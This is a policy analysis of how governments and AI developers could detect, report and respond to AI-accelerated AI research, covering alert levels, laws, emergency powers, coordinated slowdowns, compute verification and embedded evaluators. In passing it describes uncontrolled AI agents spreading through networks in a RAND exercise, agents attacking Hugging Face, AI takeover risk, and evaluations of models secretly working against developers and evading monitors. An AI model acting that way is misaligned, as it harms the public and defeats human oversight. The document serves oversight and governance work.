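The federal government now requires less reporting from AI developers than it did in 2024. That year, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to tell the government about planned training, security measures and the results of safety tests. It did not require them to report alarming abilities they noticed outside a formal safety test. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan called for a federal capacity to respond to AI incidents,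 and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented this as a job for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners.

### Detecting a speed-up that harms nobody

Officials can learn about research speed most easily by asking researchers. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly, about how much AI is accelerating their work. If each interview took four hours, including preparation and notes, interviewing five people at each of five companies would take an agency 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job. Researchers may exaggerate, as the emoji polls at Anthropic suggest, but the agency would still know where to look if one company's answers suddenly changed.

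The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers don't agree on the best warning signs of a loss of control. Detection relies mainly on pre-release tests and the developer's own monitoring, with little outside checking. Pre-release tests come too late if a model has already spent months speeding up research inside the company. Somani and colleagues also want governments to track computing resources.

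In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards, and a near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition covers an agent that triples the pace of research while doing exactly what researchers ask.

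A system for reporting speedups in AI research has to collect data before anything goes wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates incident reporting, a formal notice to an authority about a qualifying event, from information sharing, which goes on continuously among companies, researchers and governments. Monthly figures on research speed would count as information sharing, and companies could send them without anyone having to decide whether there was a problem.

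### Two rehearsals

Officials also have to work out what the evidence means, and two exercises show how hard this could be. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game at RAND, each with different players. They played senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the president about a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computer networks.

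The players wanted very different responses, some incompatible, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A research speed-up would raise a similar problem, because an official who thinks extra chips and staff caused it may see no reason to intervene. Players also felt the government needed a much faster way to analyse AI models. Many noted that most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector, so the government might have to rely on the company it was investigating, or on that company's rivals. They wanted a detailed plan in advance for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking such a plan requires.

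The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the other exercise in June 2024. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft building in Virginia to practise sharing information and test their response procedures. The exercise covered incidents that disrupted an AI system's behaviour and endangered the security of that system or of others connected to it.

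Both exercises therefore began with visible trouble. A drill for faster AI research would be less dramatic and perhaps harder. Officials might have two hours to decide whether to send inspectors, based on one company's estimate of a 3x speedup, a rival's estimate of 1.4x, an employee's warning and her chief executive's denial.

### Alert levels and who could declare them

A tiered alert system saves time by settling some decisions before the emergency. Each level needs a trigger, a person who can declare it, actions that follow automatically and a rule for ending it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

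China has an established emergency system that it can extend to AI. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, then respond to the emergency itself, and finally repair the damage. A national standards committee has applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines that set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

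Zhang and colleagues propose using developers' safety policies for the two phases before an emergency. Each developer would announce which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what result would trigger stronger safeguards and what those safeguards are. It would then repeat the tests at set intervals. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. The proposal could cover research speed if regulators added a threshold for it, but Zhang and colleagues concentrate on capabilities such as helping people build weapons. They acknowledge that China's current rules mostly deal with content and security rather than catastrophes.

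Health and nuclear agencies have longer experience of deciding who raises an alarm. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak might be an international emergency. The organisation's director-general then decides whether it is one, after consulting an expert committee. Nuclear regulators share a seven-level scale for accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that such arrangements help because nobody has to negotiate the meaning of an alarm during a crisis.

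The levels below show what a system for research speed might contain. The figures are examples, and the emergency level would need a new law in the United States.

| Level | Trigger | Who declares it | What follows | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A developer or evaluator estimates at least 1.5x | Head of a technical office | Monthly figures become weekly, and interviews begin | After three months below 1.5x |
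| Warning | Two kinds of evidence point to at least 2x, or one estimate reaches 3x | Chair of a national task force, advised by independent experts | Inspectors arrive within three days, and leaders of Congress receive a briefing | After 60 days, unless renewed |
| Emergency | Research is at 3x or more, and the developer can't show that it controls the models doing the work | The president, with written reasons to Congress | Named training runs stop, and security tightens | After 30 days, unless Congress extends it |

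Anthropic would have been on Watch by September 2026 and might have reached Warning in November, when it said it had met its own threshold. A Warning brings only inspectors and briefings, so few people would go to court over whether the true figure was 1.9x or 2x.

Alert levels coordinate people only if they know how others will respond. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. Each plan would state what evidence would make the organization act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority running the registry could then look for gaps. For example, a developer might plan to stop when the government asks, while the government plans to ask only after the developer reports an incident. Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if research speeds up without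 an incident, neither party will act.

Companies have reasons to avoid such a registry. Mengesha points out that a firm pays for its own precautions while everybody shares the benefit, and that vague plans leave managers more freedom. He suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts, and requiring firms to post bonds that they forfeit if they don't act when their own triggers are met. The bonds would also give companies a reason to understate how fast their research is moving.

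### Acting and recovering

Wasil and colleagues say that in the first 48 hours of an intelligence explosion, the government should halt further development of the dangerous model, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security. They expect it would probably nationalise AI development and seek an agreement with China over the following weeks or years.

Acting early matters because some failures can't be reversed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. An emergency order may help in the costly cases, but in the others the useful work has to be done beforehand, by making computer networks and other targets harder for an AI to attack. RAND's players similarly asked for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

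The October practices give the most practical account of recovery. A company should rebuild its systems from verified copies, test its monitors and shutdown controls, and replay the incident to see whether the improved safeguards would have caught it. Managers should record why they decided to restart and what risk they accepted. If the problem is the speed of research, there is no incident to replay, so the company might instead have to show that its reviewers catch 90% of planted errors at the new volume of work.

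Recovery also includes the rest of society. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries will compete partly on how well they withstand frequent AI accidents, because accidents reduce what they gain from the technology. On this view, a country that builds advanced AI more slowly could still do better in the end if it manages the damage well. A government that accepted this argument would have a selfish reason to pay for backup systems, whether or not it believed in an intelligence explosion.

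### What authorities could do within weeks

Existing laws give several authorities some power over AI developers. Few of those powers apply if a company's research has sped up but it has not released a new model or had an incident.

| Law or body | What it provides | Would faster research alone trigger anything? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Demands for information, model evaluations, limits on sales and fines | Nothing automatic |
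| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Possibly, if the developer's risk assessment covers it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | No report, though a developer's own framework might require a response |
| Illinois's audit rules, from 2028 | Audits | Nothing before 2028 |
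| White House accord | Voluntary internal controls, outside auditors and an oversight committee | No legal duty, though an auditor might notice |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advice and coordination | No, though its leaders can ask questions |

The European Commission has the widest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed a set amount of training compute, but the speed of development does not trigger this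 requirement.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to show compliance with the Act, comes closer to addressing the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe how it requires developers to define levels of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might exceed the highest level. Faster research would make such an estimate out of date, but it would not count as a serious incident, so the Code's deadlines for those, some as short as two days, would not apply. The Commission could use its powers over models already on sale to ask questions, but it could not send an inspector to stop a training run in California.

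California's SB 53 covers more of what happens inside AI companies than most laws do. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An honest summary would have to mention faster research if the developer thought it increased the chance of a catastrophe, but could leave it out if the developer considered it harmless.

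SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, which could turn a voluntary threshold into a legal duty. If a company promised to stop training at a 3x speedup in AI research and carried on, California's attorney general could take it to court. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of the valuation Anthropic sought in its share sale. A company could also write a framework that requires little of it, as Anthropic's does when a rival is close behind. The law's deadlines for reporting incidents, which shorten to 24 hours when people face imminent death or serious injury, don't apply to increases in research speed.

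New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and carry out safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report the most urgent incidents, compared with 24 in California, but an acceleration in research doesn't trigger either deadline. Illinois's audits might eventually reveal that a company's research had sped up, but too late for anyone who needs the information in 2027.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force, though Trump has called it "morally binding". iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to create internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and judge whether the companies are keeping to the accord. The auditors will monitor the safety of AI models, so they may see figures on research speed, but none of the commitments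 iDNES.cz lists specifies a speed at which anyone must act.

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. The leaders told companies they would not tolerate delayed notification, but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the group will consider how to improve the federal response under existing legal powers.

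Whether companies should have a legal duty to notify the government is still a question for the task force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter raises this question for security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Even a new duty to report such incidents might not cover research speed. Fast research is not itself a crime, so it falls outside the work of the Justice Department's own task force, which pursues unlawful misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

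Older federal laws could help officials get information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions about their business, and in January 2024 it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large investors and partners 45 days to do so. Biden's reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, which a president could use again if Congress has kept the relevant parts in force. Congress can also issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. None of these powers clearly allows the government to stop a lawful training run. A president who wanted to stop one would have to persuade the company or stretch a law written for another purpose.

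### A developer measures 3x in January

Suppose that on 11 January 2027 a developer in California estimates that its research is moving at 3x. The newest model exists only inside the company, and no safeguard has failed. The developer sells older models in Europe and has signed the White House accord.

The developer's researchers and chief executive know about the speedup on the first day. If the company is Anthropic, METR's staff there might see the figures within days, and METR could publish a warning. At a company without such an arrangement, outsiders might not learn anything for weeks. A listed company that isn't selling new shares can generally wait until its next regular report to tell investors. Outsiders could also find out on several later dates.

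| Date | Event | Earlier-pace progress since 11 January |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Last promised date for the accord's committee to meet | 2 months |
| 12 February | The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end | 3 months |
| 31 March | California receives a risk summary, if the developer sent its last one on 31 December | 8 months |
| 1 April | The developer answers an FTC order sent on 15 February | 8 months |

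The committee might not ask about research speed, and the task force might finish its report without hearing of the measurement. The FTC would send its order only if it already had some reason to ask, which an employee could provide. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety. An employee who knows only that research has tripled in speed can't be sure this qualifies, and may decide not to risk her job.

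If she speaks up on 1 February, officials still have to judge whether the figure is right. With the same proportional uncertainty as METR's estimate for Anthropic, a measurement of 3x would have a range of about 2.4x to 4.4x. Even the lower end would be alarming. But METR's estimates varied much more when it changed its assumptions about task difficulty, so officials would want the company's data and someone able to reanalyse it. Without the company's help, they might wait until April for the data.

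The decision would probably go to the president, because the task force reports to him and his chief of staff. Trump has said that regulation should not stifle AI development, so he might respond with a phone call to evidence that would lead another president to demand a stop. Congress could act separately. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won both chambers in November, which would let their committees issue subpoenas from early 2027. Passing a law against Trump's wishes would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

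The European Commission could ask about the developer's existing models and warn that it would examine the new one closely before any sale. California's attorney general could act if the developer had broken its own framework or left a known danger out of its summary. For at least the first month, only the developer would have both the evidence and a clear right to stop the work.

Requiring companies to report quickly would speed up the government's response more than any new power to intervene. If the company had three days to report the measurement, experts took ten days to check it and officials took two to decide, a response could begin on 26 January. By then, research would have advanced as much as it did in a month and a half at the earlier pace. Waiting for California's summary would mean eight months passed before anyone in government read the measurement. The reporting requirement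 would cost little if the estimate turned out to be wrong, because most of the expense is ten days of work by a few experts.

### How emergency powers could be misused

A government that can stop a training run can also favour a friendly company, punish a hostile one or take the best model for itself. Wasil and colleagues expect nationalisation after an intelligence explosion, but also describe a scenario in which an AI company's leaders use their model to overpower the government. Nationalisation would transfer such a model from company executives to political appointees, who might be just as tempted to use it to seize power.

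Safety checks can also come to serve other purposes. In China, providers of public chatbots and similar services must pass an assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers must show that their models are reliable, respect people's rights and uphold "core socialist values". The same official can therefore hold back a model because it is unsafe or because of its political output.

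National emergencies in the United States often remain in force long after the events that prompted them. A president can declare one without Congress and renew it every year, and the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Bills introduced since 2019 would end most declared emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. A similar limit would suit an AI emergency because the president would need a majority in Congress to continue it.

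Other safeguards limit who makes the judgement and what it allows officials to do. Mengesha would have an independent technical panel with rotating members choose the scenarios, so that neither companies nor officials could easily capture the process. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times. The task force's report is supposed to cover civil liberties and the effects of excessive regulation. A law could also let officials halt a run but forbid them to use the model or transfer it to another agency. That would rule out nationalisation as a rescue, which some people would consider a serious loss, but it would make a false alarm much less useful to anyone seeking power.

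If AI research is moving at three times its earlier pace, three days of review by a judge before a halt would allow as much progress as nine days at the earlier pace, which is acceptable in most cases. Thirty days of debate in Congress would allow three months' worth. The law could therefore require the judge's review before a halt and the debate in Congress during it, when the model is no longer improving. If the alarm was false, the developer would bear the cost of staying halted during the debate, and Congress could compensate it.

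The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that uncertainty about advanced AI means policymakers need to be better informed and able to respond quickly. A frightened government without emergency powers would probably improvise from broad old laws with few limits. Opponents of emergency powers may prefer not to create any, but a narrow power written beforehand, with an expiry date, would be harder to abuse than those laws.

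## Proposals for developers and countries to slow down together

An emergency law can stop training in only one country, and a company can stop only its own training. Governments and companies may hesitate to stop if their rivals can continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down, but each gains by continuing.

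The idea of developers slowing down together predates the present acceleration. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed that developers pause together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought a company should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The proposals debated in 2026 respond to the speed of research as well as to what a finished model can do.

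### What the four proposals would limit

"Pacing the Frontier", a short letter from employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signatories want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this choice because people can support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it is time for one. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objects that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's break-ins to the end of humanity. The vague wording probably helped attract 1,224 signatures by the next day, but it leaves open what evidence would justify a slowdown.

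Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
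2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Training would continue under this plan, and Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the second and third steps. The second step includes a waiver from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. The third step has four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. The third of these levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included speed limits among five principles for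 legislation, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and pacing in general. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Greenblatt, who had earlier ranked plans by the political will they require, is a co-author. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, presumably means that each could destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but doesn't expect events to follow it. The scenario's dates already look late, since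 the organisation's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, two years before the deal. In November they called for an industry-wide pause first and then an international agreement, as Mowshowitz reports.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in November. He thinks that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry about a 50% risk of an AI takeover. He would probably slow down now, until there is enough security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. The letter's signatories want people to develop measures for slowing down while research continues at its present speed, which works only if the measures are ready in time. For example, the measures might take 18 months to develop and be needed after 24 months' worth of progress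 at the earlier pace. If research moved at twice that pace, they would be six months late, while slowing to the earlier pace would leave six months to spare. This first slowdown is difficult because it has to happen before anyone can properly verify it.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would check | Start and end | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet, but later the pace of automated AI research | Left open | Work on the tools starts now, with no stated trigger for using them | Not named, though the effort is to be international |
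| Amodei's three steps | The rate of capability progress, including self-improvement | Evaluators inside each company | Evaluators start at once, the rest when companies and governments agree | A rival to negotiate with while denying it advanced chips |
| Plan A | Progress towards superintelligence, and secret research | Other countries and companies, using published research and a verification system | From a deal in 2029 until 2040 | Signs the deal and opens its research |
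| Christiano's lectures | Frontier development in general | Depends on new transparency rules and shared safety standards | From now until people can reliably brake later | International coordination, as well as action at home |

### Who supports pacing and who rejects it

The letter's signatories include senior people at competing companies, among them Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist at OpenAI), Shengjia Zhao (chief scientist at Meta) and Anca Dragan (head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind) (Fortune, 2026). The signatures equal about 10% of Anthropic's staff on LinkedIn, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, including its AI laboratory, according to a count quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, but wrote only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, signed because he thinks it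 would be negligent to have no plan for a slowdown, though he does not know whether one will ever be necessary.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support after Amodei's September essay. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman says that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks. These endorsements committed the companies to little, since only the first of the three steps calls for a company to act on its own. Some legislators had already asked for more. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

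President Trump rejected the idea within days. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The concern about losing to China would apply even if the danger from AI were real. For people who oppose a slowdown because they doubt the danger, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises the useful question of what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds. Anyone who would then want a slowdown has a reason to support building the tools now, which is all the employees asked for.

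Chinese state media were hostile for a different reason. The Global Times described Amodei's plan, which includes tighter controls on chips for China, as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

### Verifying a limit on chips and on algorithms

If nobody can verify a slowdown, it will last only as long as the participants trust each other. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls a joint slowdown an extremely complex form of arms control, because several companies in several countries would have to agree.

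Compute accounting is the easiest part to do from outside. Inspectors could count a company's chips from sales and customs records, compare the total with its electricity use, and calculate the largest training run it could carry out:

computing power used = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds.

A treaty could set a maximum number of operations for each training run. A run on 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of capacity for 90 days, uses about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors would also need the company's job records to check compliance, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

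Better algorithms weaken such a limit. The table below takes Anthropic's example of a normal year and shows how the pace would change if AI made algorithms improve three times as fast.

| One year of progress | Computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Combined gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3x | 3x | 9x | 1x |
| Faster algorithms | 3x | 27x | 81x | 2x |
| Faster algorithms, no extra computing power | 1x | 27x | 27x | 1.5x |
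| Faster algorithms, two-thirds less computing power | ⅓x | 27x | 9x | 1x |

If computing power were frozen, progress would still run at one and a half times its normal pace. To bring it back to normal, the companies would have to give up two-thirds of the computing power they use for training. The third row probably overstates the problem, because a freeze would also limit the chips researchers have for testing new algorithms. But any limit on chips would have to tighten as algorithms improved, and outside inspectors can't tell by how much.

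The New Indian Express makes the same point about verification, using two nuclear treaties as examples. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests that others could detect from a distance but allowed underground tests. The SALT agreements, which Amodei offers as a model for his speed limit, capped missiles that satellites could count. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the rate of AI self-improvement. The closest measure is METR's estimate for Anthropic, but its range of 1.3x to 3x is too wide to show whether a developer had exceeded a limit of, say, 1.5x.

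Embedded evaluators could narrow that range, because they can see the scores and training compute of each internal model. If a new model matches the last one's score with a third of the computing power, efficiency has tripled, whatever the reason. But evaluators may not learn the reason. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. An evaluator who can't see the architecture can still detect a gain after training but will find it harder to predict the next one. The scores also won't reflect a discovery that the company has not yet used.

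Evaluators can uncover such a discovery through interviews if they ask the right people and get honest answers. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 researchers know that it is breaking a limit. An evaluator who interviews 50 researchers at random has about a 65% chance of meeting at least one of them. If AI agents do most of the secret work and only two people know about it, the chance falls to about 10%. Interviews therefore become less useful as AI takes over research, which is when a speed limit matters most.

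Whistleblower protection helps when evaluators don't know whom to ask. Unlike California's SB 53, the law would have to protect anyone who reports a breach of the limit, even if the breach isn't dangerous. An employee may also have little evidence to show, because a better training method may fit into a few pages of code, while a data centre is hard to hide. In an international deal, each country would have to promise not to prosecute people who talk to foreign inspectors, and employees might reasonably doubt that promise.

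Plan A would deal with hidden algorithms by making research public. Inspectors would then know how much a given number of chips could achieve and could adjust the limit accordingly. But a secret project could use the published methods too, and would then need far fewer hidden chips to cause trouble. Making research public therefore makes it more important to find every large group of chips.

### Embedded evaluators by December 2026

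The evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan that companies have started to carry out. When Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems in October, it also set out what it thinks evaluators need. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions as expertise, independence from the company, enough access to see how it trains and safeguards its models, and freedom to publish. METR is only partly free to publish, since Anthropic can still require some redactions. The six also work separately from the rest of METR, so colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their findings.

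OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the four organisations will do.

| Organisation | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
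| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of model behaviour |

These are substantial projects, but none is designed to measure how fast OpenAI's research is speeding up. They could support a rule requiring a company to make each model safe before continuing, but would do little to support a speed limit. At least one, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts only six weeks.

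Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This undermines the main advantage of interviews, since an employee with something to report may not want her employer to know. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

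Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but finds that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the terms as part of its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes the shortfall at both companies partly to intellectual property, which he says makes real employee-like access expensive and awkward even for a well-meaning company.

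Independence is also a problem because the companies choose their own evaluators, as CNA reports. A government could appoint the evaluators instead, or give them a legal right of entry. METR has asked developers to accept private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. A law could start with these three conditions, which would burden a company much less than sharing its algorithms.

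### Whether rivals would gain

The most common argument against slowing down is that somebody less careful will take the lead. How quickly this could happen depends on both sides' speeds. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of a Chinese one, measured at the earlier pace of progress, and is moving at twice that pace (2x) while its rival moves at 1x. If it slows to 1x, its lead stops growing but doesn't shrink. If it slows to 0.5x, the rival catches up in 16 months, as it also would if the company slowed to 1x and the rival were moving at 1.5x. A company that has pulled ahead through automated research can therefore slow down moderately for some time without losing its lead, provided its rival can't steal or copy the results.

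Amodei would protect the lead with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better defences against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Others doubt that this approach is compatible with a deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling to obtain limits on both countries. On this view, the United States would bargain with the restrictions and would have to be willing to give some of them up.

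Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously produce military domination, since energy, factories, alliances and engineers also count. Bauschard also questions whether a country that built AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these would still control it.

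The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the race as a game between two players. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. A simpler example shows why that harm matters so much. Suppose winning is worth 100 points to a country and losing is worth -100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. If only one races, it wins, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The average results for one country are as follows.

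| What the country does | Catastrophe costs 500 | Catastrophe costs 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down, and so does the other | 0 | 0 |
| Races while the other slows down | +50 | −50 |
| Slows down while the other races | −150 | −250 |
| Races, and so does the other | −100 | −300 |

If a catastrophe means losing 500 points, racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and lose 100 points. To do better, they would need a deal they could verify. If a catastrophe means losing 1,500 points, slowing down is better whatever the other does. Changing what the two governments believe about the danger could therefore achieve more than further chip controls. The preprint reaches a similar conclusion about a leader that slows down while its rival sprints. Trump's and Bessent's remarks work against such a change in beliefs by making the prize look as large as possible.

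Beliefs in China are also unfavourable to a joint slowdown at present. Kyle Chan explains in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement too, but have less computing power and think any take-off is a long way away. Officials there worry more about social stability and political content. They have little reason to slow down for a crisis they don't expect, and their companies want to catch up. Chan sees more room for cooperation on cyberattacks and runaway systems, which worry both governments.

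Official US-China talks on AI have kept to narrower subjects than the pace of research. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, from the newsletter Sinocism, recounts that the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that six months later their presidents affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei cited these steps in November as progress. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped model for an attack by the other, but it would not limit either country's research. Even the newsletter's proposal for quarterly meetings led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng sets aside the larger technological competition. An agreement on pace would have to start almost from nothing,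 though officials who had used the hotline for a year might at least know whom to contact in the other government.

### Stored computing power, delayed benefits and protected incumbents

A slowdown may also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stopped large training runs for two years but kept buying chips at the usual rate, they would have nine times as much computing power at the end. If algorithms also became nine times as efficient, the first new model could use 81 times as much effective compute as the last one. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from.

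The countries could avoid this by raising the limit gradually. If they let effective compute triple every six months, the 81-fold increase would take two years. They could also limit chip purchases, or let companies use the extra chips only to serve customers. Amodei's plan would leave room for a smaller sudden increase, because training continues throughout. But raising the limit gradually works only if the agreement survives until the end. If it collapses in a dispute, each side will have a large stock of chips and a strong reason to use them immediately. Negotiators should therefore agree in advance on how a limit ends.

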